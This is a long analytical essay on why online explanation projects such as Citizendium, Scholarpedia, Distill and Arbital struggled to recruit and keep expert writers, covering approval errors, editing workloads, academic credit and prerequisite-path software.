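In 2007 Sanger also considered it proven that a wiki could require real identities and still grow well. He now writes that vandals attacked the site in its early months and that requiring accounts in response badly slowed its growth. His later view fits Hill and Shaw's finding that wikis lost about a third of their good edits when they began to require accounts.

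### Errors in the approved articles

Approval was the main thing Citizendium offered readers that Wikipedia did not, and its welcome page described the approved articles as reliable and "of world class quality". Sanger still objected to people who judged Citizendium by those articles, because he thought no article was ever finished.

Citizendium had 31 approved articles in July 2007, according to The Signpost's *News from Citizendium* (2007), and 113 in August 2009. Editors were approving about three articles a month while authors started about 400. At that pace, approving only the existing articles would have taken 300 years.

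HaeB read some of the approved articles and listed 23 errors, or clusters of errors, in 17 of them. Twelve had remained for more than 500 days, and 14 were still there when HaeB made the list. Many were only typos, but a badly worded sentence in "Henry's law" had reversed the intended meaning for 215 days, and "Complex number" had contained a wrong geometric interpretation of division for 813 days. In three cases somebody had already corrected the draft, but the locked version still had the mistake.

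"Complex number" also had multiplication where it should have had addition. Everyone who saw the mistake agreed that it was urgent, but correcting it took several steps. An occasional contributor noticed it and corrected the draft. Somebody else spotted that edit and left a message for the editor handling the approval, who emailed the person who had nominated the article and then changed the approved version. This took three days, which is quite fast. Other errors stood for years because nobody started this process or because it stopped partway.

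Readers without accounts could not correct the draft. In August 2007, the biochemist Tim Vickers, an experienced Wikipedia contributor, noticed that Citizendium's article on DNA still contained an error that Wikipedia had fixed that February. Vickers posted about it on Citizendium's forum, but somebody deleted the post, and Vickers was still asking for a correction six months later.

HaeB gathered the sample informally, by "reading around a while" according to the slide, and did not read a matching set of Wikipedia articles in the same way. The list therefore cannot show whether Citizendium's approved articles had more errors than Wikipedia's, but it does show that at least 15 percent of the approved articles contained an error that an attentive outsider could find. HaeB thought most of the approved articles were well written. Only one item allows a direct comparison. Citizendium had copied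 a wrong date for Richard Hofstadter's doctorate from Wikipedia. An anonymous visitor later fixed the date on Wikipedia, but on Citizendium the error had stood for more than 340 days.

Approval protected a page from changes more than it checked the page for mistakes. One expert could miss a mistake, and the lock then kept out the people who might have caught it later. A site could avoid much of this problem by showing readers every later change beside the approved version, or by letting any registered author correct obvious mistakes.

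### Citizendium after Sanger

Sanger had always said he would leave after two or three years, and by the summer of 2009 he was spending most of his time on a project that could pay him. In July 2010 he said that a university or academic press might take over Citizendium, and that it was "just a matter of time" before it became a leading reference work (Gill, *University may be given the keys to Citizendium*, 2010). He stepped down that September, the month members ratified a charter, but no university took over.

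The charter created offices that a small community had trouble filling. Peirce, who chaired the election committee, reported 28 valid ballots in one election for a managing editor and four referendums. Daniel Mietchen, an earlier managing editor, told The Signpost's *News and notes* (2011) that the more such a small group dealt with regulation, the less it did for the encyclopedia. He also said that people wrongly thought of Citizendium as a site for experts only, when it had rather few.

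By September 2015, seven people had edited Citizendium in the previous 30 days. The following year, members held a referendum on abolishing the charter and the elected council. The proposal passed with nine people voting, and nobody stood for managing editor.

The members' draft policies in Citizendium's *Forum Talk:Governance/Archive 1* still gave subject experts the final say in any dispute about content. They defined an expert as somebody with a research degree, three peer-reviewed publications or similar practical experience. But one member, Peter Jackson, wrote of joining because there were supposed to be editors to settle disputes, and then discovering that "they often didn't exist". In response, Jackson had stopped editing articles for a time and only joined discussions.

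Expert guidance at Citizendium seems to have ended because hardly any experts were left. The site now labels its old charter, under which editors approved articles, as obsolete. *CZ:Council* explains that because participation is low, the managing editor finalizes the rules after listening to participants and advisers. Sanger transferred the domain name to Pat Palmer in 2020 and describes Palmer as the site's owner and editor.

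### Scholarpedia's offer to experts

Izhikevich started Scholarpedia in February 2006, eight months before Citizendium's pilot. A blog post from that October, *Scholarpedia* (2006), quotes the rules from the site's front page. An expert, either invited by Izhikevich or elected by the public, wrote each article. Anonymous reviewers had to approve it before it was published. The author normally became the article's curator, with their name and affiliation shown under the title. Readers could suggest changes, but the curator had to accept them before they entered the approved version.

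Other researchers could cite a Scholarpedia article like a journal article, so its curator gained a peer-reviewed publication as well as control of the page. A Citizendium editor could overrule authors and approve their work, but gained nothing to list on a CV. In 2006 Sanger admitted to Chillingworth that people who wrote for a living had little or no incentive to contribute, and he was counting on others who would do it for free. Five years later Mietchen told The Signpost that experts have few incentives to contribute to projects that give them no credit.

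By May 2009 Scholarpedia's authors included 16 Nobel laureates and four winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Scholarpedia averaged about 140 new pages a year up to 2018, while Citizendium's editors approved about 40 articles a year up to August 2009. The comparison is rough, because Scholarpedia covered only scientific subjects and its experts both wrote and checked the articles. Still, it supports Olah and Carter's point about recognition. Hundreds of busy researchers wrote for Scholarpedia when it offered them credit in a form universities already understood.

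Named ownership still makes other people less willing to improve the page, as Hill pointed out. It also ties each page to one person, who may change fields, retire or stop answering email. Scholarpedia lets curators hand over their articles, but somebody has to want the job, and the original author already has the credit for the publication.

Izhikevich tried to improve both recruitment and upkeep with a redesign that took effect in late 2011. According to *New Open Scholarpedia (Encyclopedia of Computational Neuroscience)* (Izhikevich, 2012), people could now nominate themselves to write an article if at least two curators sponsored them, although he temporarily reduced this to one. The sponsors had to confirm that the nominee was "the top world expert on the topic". Students and junior researchers could hardly meet that standard, so they were to co-write with somebody famous. The redesign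 was also meant to give curators more reason to maintain their articles, which suggests that many had not been doing so.

### Whether Scholarpedia failed or finished

Scholarpedia's growth fell from about 140 new pages a year to about three. It had 1,804 content pages in November 2018, 1,812 in November 2021 and 1,816 in December 2022. In 2024 it added seven articles. The page totals come from the wiki software, which may count some unfinished pages, but this would not affect the trend much. Nearly 1,000 people still registered between 2018 and 2022.

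Scholarpedia arguably finished its work. Its first three subjects were computational neuroscience, dynamical systems and computational intelligence, all close to Izhikevich's own research. He knew the people in those fields and could personally ask them to write articles. A specialist encyclopedia needs a limited number of articles, and once the leading expert on each topic has written one, there are few invitations left to send. His robotics company, Brain Corporation, pays for the servers and says that it benefits from the coverage of computational neuroscience, and the encyclopedia may be nearly complete for that purpose.

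The argument is much weaker for the other subjects. By August 2023 Scholarpedia had added physics, astrophysics, celestial mechanics and touch, for a total of seven focal areas. If its 1,816 pages were divided equally among them, each would have about 260. That may be plenty for the sense of touch, but it is far too few for physics. Even the original fields have kept producing ideas that deserve an article.

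The sponsorship rule gave the project a chance to grow beyond one person's contacts. No yearly counts from before 2018 are available to show its early effect, but it did not keep the project growing. Sponsors had to be existing curators, so the new route still depended on people recruited through the old one.

Scholarpedia probably covered much of what its founder's network could write about, but then failed to become the broader encyclopedia of science suggested by the subjects it added later. Counts of new articles by field and year would test this. If new articles stopped at the same time in neuroscience, where most topics already had an article, and in physics, where most did not, a shortage of topics could not explain why they stopped.

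### Shirky, Sanger and Carr

Days after Sanger announced Citizendium, Clay Shirky, a writer on internet culture, predicted that it would fail. He argued that experts are "social facts". As the Institute for the Future of the Book's *a fork in the road II* summarizes his point, people defer to a doctor or a judge because institutions back the title, and Citizendium was adopting the titles without the institutions. It would ask contributors to defer to a person, whereas Wikipedia's contributors defer to a contribution by leaving it in place. Shirky expected that certifying experts and deferring to them would "sandbag the system, making it too annoying to use". Cory Doctorow's summary, Boing Boing's *Clay Shirky* (2006), also predicted endless fights over who counted as an expert.

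Sanger replied within days. *Shirky and Sanger, or the costs of crowdsourcing* (O'Neil, 2010) quotes him as saying that people would "self-select for the ability to defer", meaning that those who disliked the rules would stay away. In the comments on Rough Type he agreed that a project has to use some social process to identify experts, but treated choosing a good one as a practical matter. Editors would work alongside authors without having to inspect everything the public wrote, and would decide only when there was a dispute or an article was ready for approval.

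Nicholas Carr, who wrote the Rough Type blog, thought both of them had missed the distinction between expertise and what he called "intellectual authority". He argued that expertise is real and fairly easy to recognize, but does not settle who should have this authority. In his example, any of ten plumbers could install the pipes in a house, and the owner would not care about small differences in technique. But if somebody had to choose one of the ten to write the definitive explanation of plumbing, each might nominate himself. Carr thought Citizendium would leave that choice to a crowd and end up with the same quarrels as Wikipedia. He preferred to grant authority by fiat, either by appointing a respected expert or by hiring a good writer to combine what several experts said.

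Early results favoured Shirky. The Technology Liberation Front's *citizendium turns one point still unclear* (2007) concluded that Sanger had not proved Shirky wrong and that there was no sign of the promised explosion of growth. In 2010 O'Neil reached a similar conclusion after counting 65 editors and 3,492 authors on Citizendium. O'Neil's explanation was that Citizendium, unlike Wikipedia, could not let new contributors start instantly or assure them that many people would read their work.

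Shirky was right that Citizendium would fail to grow, but the record supports only part of his explanation. The approval process did cost more effort than the volunteers could supply. There is much less sign that authors resented the experts. Jackson's complaint was that there were too few editors to defer to. Martin Cohen, a philosophy editor whom the constables had banned, told Gill for *Wikipedia founder's scholarly web venture plays host to a war of words* (2009) that another member had resigned because specialists' views carried too little weight. Cohen also said the experts agreed with one another even less than Wikipedia's amateurs did, which Sanger denied. (A homeopath largely wrote the approved article on homeopathy, so credentials did not guarantee a mainstream view either.)

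The German encyclopedia Wikiweise also makes it harder to blame expert authority, because it gave experts no formal role and stalled much as Citizendium did. A former administrator of the German Wikipedia started it in 2005 with real names and stricter standards. HaeB reports that it had 5,200 articles in February 2008 and 6,300 in August 2009, and that edits had fallen from about 20 a day to about 8. Both projects required registration and had to compete with an established Wikipedia, and either obstacle could have been enough to stop them.

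Sanger's prediction about self-selection was more accurate than his forecast of growth. He reported almost no vandalism in the first year, and most people who stayed seem to have accepted the editors' role. But a rule that attracts only people willing to defer to editors also reduces the number who join, and he badly underestimated how much this would matter.

Scholarpedia is the closest test of Carr's proposal, since Izhikevich usually chose the author and made that person responsible for the page. It produced far more expert-written articles than Citizendium, which supports Carr's proposal and weakens any general claim that an online encyclopedia cannot defer to people. Carr did not foresee that appointing authorities one at a time would limit the project to the people one editor-in-chief could recruit. Neither site tried paying skilled writers to combine the experts' knowledge, an idea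 Carr thought was probably impractical.

Anthony Cowley, a commenter on Carr's post, made perhaps the most accurate prediction. Cowley pointed out that an editor needs both knowledge of the subject and a reason to do the work, and asked whether people with credentials would want to spend much time on Citizendium. Few of them did. Scholarpedia gave experts a reason to write an article once, but hardly any reason to revise it later.

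## The labour of editing good explanations: Distill

Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, an AI research group, launched Distill in March 2017 after running it informally for several months. Like Izhikevich at Scholarpedia, they hoped that academic credit would persuade experts to write explanations. They also gave authors a great deal of help, and an editor sometimes spent more than a full working week on one article. The journal published 43 articles on machine learning. In July 2021 the editors stopped taking submissions, partly because they were burnt out and partly because they no longer believed that authors needed a journal.

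### What an interactive article added

Distill's articles were web pages, often with diagrams that readers could change. Some explained known methods and others reported new research. Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) explains a common way of speeding up gradient descent, which searches for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill:

w(k+1) = w(k) − α∇f(w(k))

Here w is the current guess, ∇f is the slope and α sets the size of the step. Momentum adds a memory of earlier slopes, z, which fades at a rate set by β:

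z(k+1) = βz(k) + ∇f(w(k))
w(k+1) = w(k) − αz(k+1)

People usually compare momentum to a heavy ball rolling down a hill. Goh accepts the comparison but points out that it leaves much unexplained, including why momentum creates oscillations of its own.

Goh's article uses a bowl-shaped function, for which the error splits into independent parts. Gradient descent multiplies each part by 1 − αλ at every step, where λ is the bowl's curvature in that direction. One diagram shows three parts, with λ equal to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a slider for α. A small α hardly shrinks the part in the flattest direction, and an α above 2 makes the part in the steepest direction overshoot further at every step. The best α is 2 / (0.01 + 1), or about 1.98, and even then the slowest part shrinks by only 2 percent a step. A later diagram adds a slider for β. With the best α and β, the error eventually shrinks by about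 18 percent a step, so cutting it to a hundredth takes roughly 23 steps instead of 230.

A printed paper could give the same formulas, but the sliders let readers find out for themselves why no single step size suits every direction. The editors' review of their first year, Distill (2018), adds that building an interactive diagram revealed where Goh's own thinking had been incomplete. The editors did not test whether readers learned more from interactive diagrams. Some later articles linked to notebooks, pages where readers could rerun and change the code, and about 3 percent of those articles' readers opened one.

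### How an article got through

Authors built each article with Distill's template and stored it on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Distill's submission page allows one to four weeks for an editor's first assessment and one to three months for peer review. Reviewers judged whether the article advanced the field's discussion, communicated outstandingly well, and was open about its weaknesses. Their comments on GitHub became public when the article did.

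Distill reviewed articles before publication, but readers could still propose corrections afterwards. Some sent in typo fixes and others edited whole articles. If an author did not address a serious objection, the editors could display it in the margin. This gave Distill a way to deal with known errors like those that persisted on Citizendium's locked pages.

Distill warned authors on its submission page that a good article often took more than 100 hours. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, advised authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. Greydanus started over from scratch a couple of times but still recommended the experience, largely because the editors had spent so much time teaching.

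The article counts come from ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* and its pages for later years. The other columns are based on the titles and author lists.

| Year | Articles | Outside the two "threads" | With Olah or Carter as an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 2021 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 43 | 28 | 22 |

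The rise in 2020 came from Distill's new threads, which were collections of related articles, mostly by the same few people. One thread was about reverse-engineering an image-recognition network and the other was about self-organizing systems. Outside the threads, output peaked at eight articles in 2019 and then fell, so the journal was not attracting a growing number of new authors.

### The case for a journal

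Olah explained the plan in a blog post, colah (2017). Olah's earlier articles on machine learning had taken 50 to 200 hours each. People had read them more than two million times, and some university courses used them. Yet explaining other people's discoveries often felt illegitimate to Olah, who felt pressure to do something else, as did others in the field. Olah hoped that a journal would make explanation count as a real academic contribution. It would also give co-authors a neutral place to publish, because readers tend to credit a blog's owner for whatever appears there.

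Distill's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, similarly complains that researchers who produced something unusual, such as an interactive tool, often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional "proxy paper" about it, which meant doing much of the work twice. Distill's articles had the standard identifiers and appeared in Google Scholar, an index of academic papers. Michael Nielsen, who was on the steering committee, expected this to help authors get credit (Nielsen 2017, *Distill*). He also announced the launch for Y Combinator, a start-up investor.

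Distill also planned an annual prize for clear explanation, legally separate from the journal. According to Distill's page about the prize, each award would be $10,000, from a fund of $125,000, enough for 12 awards. Olah gave $25,000, and the other donors were Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, the AI company DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. The judges aimed to decide by the end of February 2018. They received 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that they had no good way to assess, and by August they had awarded nothing. The editors partly blamed their own perfectionism.

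### Why the editors changed their minds

The editors rejected the theory behind the journal for two reasons in their closing announcement, Distill (2021). Institutions open to unusual work seemed to take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative institutions were not persuaded even when a journal had published it. The editors had also come to think that the main obstacle was the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. A journal could not supply many more people with both skills.

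Their first reason is an impression, and they gave no data on hiring or promotion. Many of Distill's authors worked at companies, where publications probably matter less than at a university, so the editors may have seen few careers that a journal could have helped. By August 2018 Distill had published only 12 papers, although it had more than a million readers and its papers averaged 23 citations each. Its authors were getting the usual signs of academic success, so a lack of attention doesn't explain why there were so few papers.

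The second reason has better support, because the editors had tried to remove the obstacle themselves. They knew that most researchers lacked the design skills, so they taught authors and helped redraw diagrams. In 2018 they estimated that this work could take 20 to 80 hours per article. In 2021 they recalled often spending 50 hours or more on an early article, about as long as they would have needed to write a short one themselves.

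### Mentors, judges and authors

Distill's editors mentored authors whose articles they might have to reject. A mentor is supposed to be on the author's side, and in 2018 the editors described combining the two roles as paralysing. Some authors waited a long time for a decision. Their mentoring also often came too late, because an article's basic structure was hard to change by the time somebody submitted it.

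Editing this heavily could also turn an editor into an author. Authors sometimes offered co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward for the work, but the editor could then no longer judge the article independently. Greydanus's article, which lists Greydanus and Olah as authors, may be an example. Greydanus describes working on it with Olah and others from the editorial team.

In August 2018 the editors formally dropped mentoring and began considering only complete articles. They also began bringing in a temporary outside editor when there was a conflict of interest. Mentoring evidently continued, because in 2021 they still described feedback and mentoring as the largest part of their work.

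At 50 hours of editing each, the five articles of 2017 would have taken 250 hours. Using the 2018 range of 20 to 80 hours per article, they would have taken 100 to 400. The 13 articles of 2020 would have taken 650 hours at 50 hours each, but this is probably too high, since the editors had cut back by then and many of those articles were their own.

Split between Olah and Carter, 250 hours a year is about two and a half hours a week each, which seems too little to cause burnout on its own. The estimate leaves out the time they spent on rejected submissions, prize entries and upkeep of the template. It also leaves out the three 2017 articles they wrote themselves, which at 100 hours per article add another 300 hours, though co-authors did some of that work. Everyone did this unpaid, on top of a regular job.

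The editors blamed their burnout on conflicting and unachievable goals as well as the hours. They wanted to help people whom they then had to turn away, and they constantly felt they were falling short of the standard they set for every article. They also found it hard to decide how much they owed each author. Their explanation seems right, because an editor who has promised to make an article excellent has no obvious place to stop, unlike one who has promised only a verdict. Distill's editors had too much work at a single step, whereas Nupedia's review process had too many steps.

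By 2021 reviews had become slow, much like those at an ordinary journal. The editors considered handing Distill over to others but felt protective of its unusual style. They preferred to stop, and worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage someone else from starting a better journal.

### Google's share of the authors

In *Distill*, the blogger dshr (2017) admired the format but asked how the journal would pay for such skilled design help when it apparently charged authors nothing. The blogger thought the journal's independence might be in doubt if Google and Y Combinator were paying.

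Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, questioned Distill's independence from Google in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). He counted 26 authors in the first ten articles, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors of the journal. Google also owned the journal's web address, and Anderson found no sign that Distill was a separate legal entity. The editors did not answer his questions. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen largely represents publishing companies, and that people already took Distill seriously without the management layer Anderson recommended.

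Anderson's figures must refer to author credits, because six of the 12 belong to Olah and five to Carter. Only three of the 15 different authors had been editors, which makes Distill look better than the credits do. It looks worse when articles are counted, because Olah or Carter had helped to write seven of the first ten, although the proportion later fell to 15 of the remaining 33.

In 2021 the editors replied that few people had both the skill and the enthusiasm to write this kind of article, so naturally some of them also ran the journal. An arm's-length editor decided whether to accept any article by a colleague. The editors had even held back several of their own articles to avoid criticism, although they thought readers would have valued them. They concluded that a journal may be the wrong structure for useful work if it makes that work look corrupt.

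This is a reasonable defence of their motives, but it does not address Google's share of the authors, which also weakens the original theory. If most early authors worked at one wealthy company, often alongside the editors, their articles provide little evidence of whether academic credit could draw in researchers from elsewhere.

### Self-publication and its successors

The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites with Distill's free template. David Ha and collaborators had already done this with an article on "world models", on a separate site that belonged to no single author or institution. Self-publication is fast, and nobody has to be both mentor and judge. But authors lose the editors' 50 hours of help, so they must already have the skills or know somebody who does.

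The Transformer Circuits Thread, a site run by the AI company Anthropic, shows how well self-publication can work for people who have that support. It extends the work of Distill's thread on image-recognition networks to language models, and it was still active in 2026. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its short posts like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. One of the posts names an editor as well as its authors. Publishing informal posts avoids Distill's problem of holding every piece to the same high standard, but because Anthropic runs the site, it is not the neutral venue that Olah wanted.

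Templates have also improved. *Bringing paper to life*, a template on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lets authors write in plain text, add interactive charts and produce a PDF. It saves programming time, but authors still have to work out which diagram would make the idea clear.

Venues for this kind of work also survived. VISxAI, a workshop for interactive explanations of AI, featured an article on Gaussian processes in 2018 that Distill published the next year. IEEE VIS's *Accepted Workshops* lists VISxAI's eighth meeting in 2025, and the workshop is on the 2026 programme too. In November 2025, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* announced a web format with interactive figures. It is too early to tell whether many authors will use it.

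Distill's most productive successor is the blog post track at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, which began the track in 2022. According to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*, the 2025 track accepted 48 of 96 submissions after double-blind review. Distill published fewer articles than that in total. ICLR's *BlogTrack 2026* lists more than 50 posts. The organizers explicitly reject Distill's 100-hour standard and ask for clear writing instead of elaborate graphics.

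This supports the editors' view that effort was the main obstacle, but the track also offers credit, because a major conference reviews the posts and authors can present them there. The organizers still complain in ICLR's 2026 call for posts that blog posts get less recognition than standard papers, and that many successful research blogs belong to established researchers or to companies with teams of designers. Olah and Carter may therefore have been right that explanation needed more recognition and still have asked for too much work in return. The field has also grown since 2017, which would have increased submissions under any rules.

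Some of the ICLR posts are distillation in the strict sense. Clara Meister's post on UnigramLM, a method of splitting text into pieces for a language model, gives a derivation that Meister could not find anywhere. Other posts report new experiments. At least eight of the 2026 posts are about diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images or other data, and two of those are rival introductions for people who find the usual mathematics intimidating. Because each post is a separate article with its own authors, several groups have explained the same basic process from the beginning.

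## Explanations built from reusable pages: Arbital

Arbital's founders wanted to spare writers from re-explaining the same basic ideas. A writer could name somebody else's page as a prerequisite, and the software would put the two pages in order for any reader who needed both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the site, and Alexei Andreev began building it in January 2015 as a for-profit company. They hoped it might become the next Wikipedia. At its height it had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day, and Andreev gave up on it at the end of 2017.

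### The plan

Yudkowsky had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was 15, and writes in Arbital's *Solving online explanations* that he failed more often than he succeeded. He partly blames the web. A high-school student can't follow an explanation written for a programmer, and a mathematician would be bored by the student's version. Wikipedia can't solve this by adding a page for each of them, because readers search for the obvious name and would then have to choose between several pages. Yudkowsky wanted a site that would choose the page for each reader.

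Yudkowsky described the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev recalls in the *Arbital postmortem* that he looked into earlier attempts to map knowledge, found a "huge graveyard" of them, and turned Yudkowsky down. In January, tired of looking for a better startup idea, he changed his mind. He reasoned that at worst he would have made a tool for Yudkowsky alone.

The team planned to build Arbital in five stages, roughly in order. The site would first explain concepts better than Wikipedia does. Next it would host debates, and then notify people about replies and new pages that concerned them. Fourth, it would rate pages in a way that was hard to cheat. Fifth, it would rate users with a score called karma, which would affect what each person could do. Yudkowsky described the project in a 55-page document late in 2015. Andreev later estimated that the team had built about 15 percent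 of it.

Yudkowsky decided what the software should do and Andreev wrote the code. Andreev expected to have something to show within a few months, but he always seemed to be a month or two from finishing. Early features included a question-and-answer system and private copies of the site for other groups, although nobody else was using Arbital yet. A private version for MIRI opened in December 2015. Arbital's *Easier, better, faster, brighter* (2016) reported a very positive reception and promised to open the site to everyone by the end of March. According to Andreev, many more months passed before anyone at MIRI apart from Yudkowsky started using it.

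### How the software built a path

Any page could serve as a prerequisite, or "requisite" in Arbital's own terms. For each reader, the software recorded whether that person knew the requisite, did not know it or wanted to learn it. Authors marked which requisites their page taught and which it required. The help page on paths by Arbital lists the steps by which the software turned these links into a sequence:

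1. List what the reader wants to learn, and remove anything the reader already knows.
2. For each remaining item, find a page that teaches it. If several pages do, a scoring formula picks one.
3. Check what that page requires, and repeat the first two steps for those requirements.
4. When nothing is missing, arrange the pages so that each requisite comes before the pages that need it.

If two pages required each other, the software broke the loop arbitrarily.

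The team's main demonstration was Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a guide by Yudkowsky that began by asking readers which of four descriptions fitted them best. Suppose a nurse and a programmer both want to know how likely a patient is to be ill after a positive test. One patient in five is ill, and the test comes back positive for 90 percent of ill patients and 30 percent of healthy ones.

The nurse is rusty at algebra and asks for a basic understanding, so the software looks for a page that teaches the odds form of Bayes' rule. In a simplified version of the prerequisites, that page requires one on relative odds, which requires one on frequency diagrams, which has no prerequisites. The nurse reads the three pages in reverse order, starting with frequency diagrams. By the third, Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, the nurse can multiply the starting odds (1 to 4) by the relative likelihoods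 (90 to 30, or 3 to 1) to get 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

The programmer reads algebra easily and wants only the basics, so the guide offers a single page, Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*. It quickly works through the same problem in several ways. One way is to count patients. Of 100 patients, 42 test positive and 18 of those are ill, which again gives 43 percent. If the programmer gets lost, a button marked "Say what?" leads to a slower page, and the nurse can press "Go faster".

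The other two answers led to paths of 8 and 12 pages, for readers who also wanted to know why people consider the rule so important. Both paths include a page called "Belief revision as probability elimination", which comes fourth on the shorter path and tenth on the longer one. Only readers on the longer path have already seen the rule written with logarithms and with vectors when they reach this page. The page has to make sense to both groups, and it would also have to make sense on any other path where other authors included it.

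The team saw this kind of reuse as the main attraction for writers. In *Arbital*, Andreev (2015) promised modular pages that would let authors build on one another's explanations. Another Arbital page gives the example of a blogger writing about analysing social networks who marks graph theory as a prerequisite. Readers who have never studied graph theory get a full sequence on it that the blogger did not have to write.

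### How paths go wrong

A path works only if its readers understand nearly all of it. Losses compound from page to page, as they did across Nupedia's seven stages. If 90 percent of readers understand each page, independently of the others, about 35 percent (0.9^10) will understand all of a ten-page path.

| Pages in the path | Each page succeeds with 90% | With 95% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
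| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 12 | 28% | 54% | 89% |

Success on different pages is not independent. If the same tenth of readers got lost on every page, 90 percent would still finish the whole path successfully. Somebody who half understands the second page will probably do worse on the third, but readers can also miss a point and pick it up later. The true figure for ten pages could therefore be well above 35 percent. Even so, a long path needs much better pages than a short one, and the readers who know least get longer paths than experts who want the same thing.

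Textbooks have the same problem, since each chapter depends on earlier ones. But a textbook's author can read it from start to finish, notice that chapter six uses a symbol defined in a section that was cut from chapter four, and fix it. On Arbital, the software assembled the path, and the people who wrote its pages might never have read them in that order.

Even the Bayes guide, with one main author and months of revision, had faults. According to an author's note on the guide's closing page, the system wrongly treated the proof of Bayes' rule as a requirement, when readers needed only a technical understanding of the rule. A commenter on Arbital's *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* thought "isomorphic" too advanced a word for beginners, and another pointed out that the title used "relative odds" while the text used "relative likelihood" for the same thing. The guide's opening question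 gave readers a path based on the description they picked, but in a comment on Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a team member passed on a complaint that the question's wording did not sort people quite correctly.

The scoring formula could also keep choosing somebody else's page over a writer's own. The help page described this as "technically a feature", because two pages teaching the same requisite should be interchangeable. But two good pages on the same idea may use different notation or examples, and a later page can usually match only one of them. Other things being equal, the formula preferred the page with fewer listed requirements, so an author who listed everything a reader needed to know could lose readers to one who had left some of it out, until somebody corrected the incomplete list.

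The team spent much of 2016 refining this system on about 30 pages. Andreev thinks they worked on it for far too long, partly because Yudkowsky was never satisfied, and that more pages would have settled many of their arguments. Thirty pages were too few to test the system's two main functions, choosing between alternative pages and reusing pages across subjects. If the pages cover 30 ideas, each idea has only one page and the software has nothing to choose between. If they cover ten ideas in three versions each, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible ten-page combinations, but all of them are about a single topic, so no page is reused in another subject. A fair test would have needed a few dozen pages on each of several related subjects, or several hundred connected pages in total. Arbital eventually had hundreds of pages, but many were short definitions or unfinished drafts that were not part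 of any path.

Prerequisite maps can work when a company pays people to make them. Math Academy, which sells online mathematics courses, uses one to decide what each student should learn next. Skycak explains in *How Math Academy Creates its Knowledge Graph* that the company makes the map by hand and that the secret is a very large amount of tedious work. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that Arbital's basic idea was sound and that volunteers were unlikely to do the work it required.

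### Many people wanted to read

In April 2016 Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined the company, and the team made mathematics its main subject. Yudkowsky and Andreev had started Arbital mostly to explain AI safety, but they thought a site about AI safety, written largely by Yudkowsky, would never gain wide acceptance. Mathematics was also less likely to start arguments. *Arbital scope* (Bruylant, 2016) excluded even the history of mathematics and the lives of mathematicians for the time being, because almost any other topic had more potential for controversy.

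The team invited people they admired to a writing party with snacks and mathematics jokes. Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!* promised more parties. Eric Bruylant, who had worked with the Wikipedia community, helped build a small group of regulars in an online chat room. About a dozen people came back each week to write a few pages. They enjoyed one another's company and wrote some good explanations, but Andreev found progress far too slow.

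Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn* reports that 77 percent of respondents to a survey about the Bayes guide wanted to learn other topics in the same way. Asked whether they would send the guide to a friend, 45 percent answered "definitely" and another 45 percent "probably". These figures probably overstate readers' enthusiasm, because people who gave up early are unlikely to have filled in the survey. Most of the site's 50 to 200 daily readers also came from an older introduction to Bayes' theorem by Yudkowsky, which redirected to Arbital.

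Andreev eventually realized that nearly everyone who praised the idea imagined someone else doing the writing. In a status post, *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), he estimates that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours. That is much less than the 100 hours Distill asked for, but a path needs several such pages. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a well-regarded guide to logarithms, and the team hoped to publish similar guides often, but they found very few people who could write that well and had time to do it for free.

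A commenter on the status post asked whether Arbital had considered paying for explanations. Andreev replied that it had, but that this was "not scalable". He was right if the aim was to replace Wikipedia. But in August 2016 the company had raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Assuming a rate of $50 an hour, an explanation that took ten hours to write would have cost $500. A third of the money would have bought 200 of them, which is much of the material the path system needed for a proper test. The commenter had similarly suggested paying for a first wave of explanations on popular topics and hoping that volunteers would build on them.

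### Why one mathematician declined

The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan apparently wrote the most detailed account of why someone would refuse to write for Arbital. The team asked Yuan to write explanations in 2016. Yuan promised to think about it but made only a few small edits, although Yuan found writing on a question-and-answer site for mathematics "if anything too easy and addictive".

On that site, Yuan answered people's questions, and they often wrote back with thanks. Each question supplied a topic, and its wording showed what the person had misunderstood. Writing for Arbital seemed to Yuan too much like writing for Wikipedia. Yuan would have had to choose a topic and guess what would confuse unknown readers, without ever learning whether the page had helped anyone.

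Yuan also disliked both ways of contributing to a sequence. Writing only a few pages meant relying on other people's pages, which Yuan had not checked and which might be unclear, and fitting into their way of presenting the subject even if Yuan had a better one. Writing the whole sequence avoided this, but required remembering everything the earlier pages covered while imagining many kinds of reader, which was too much effort to take on casually. Yuan thought being asked to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob and then to Charlie would have felt quite different.

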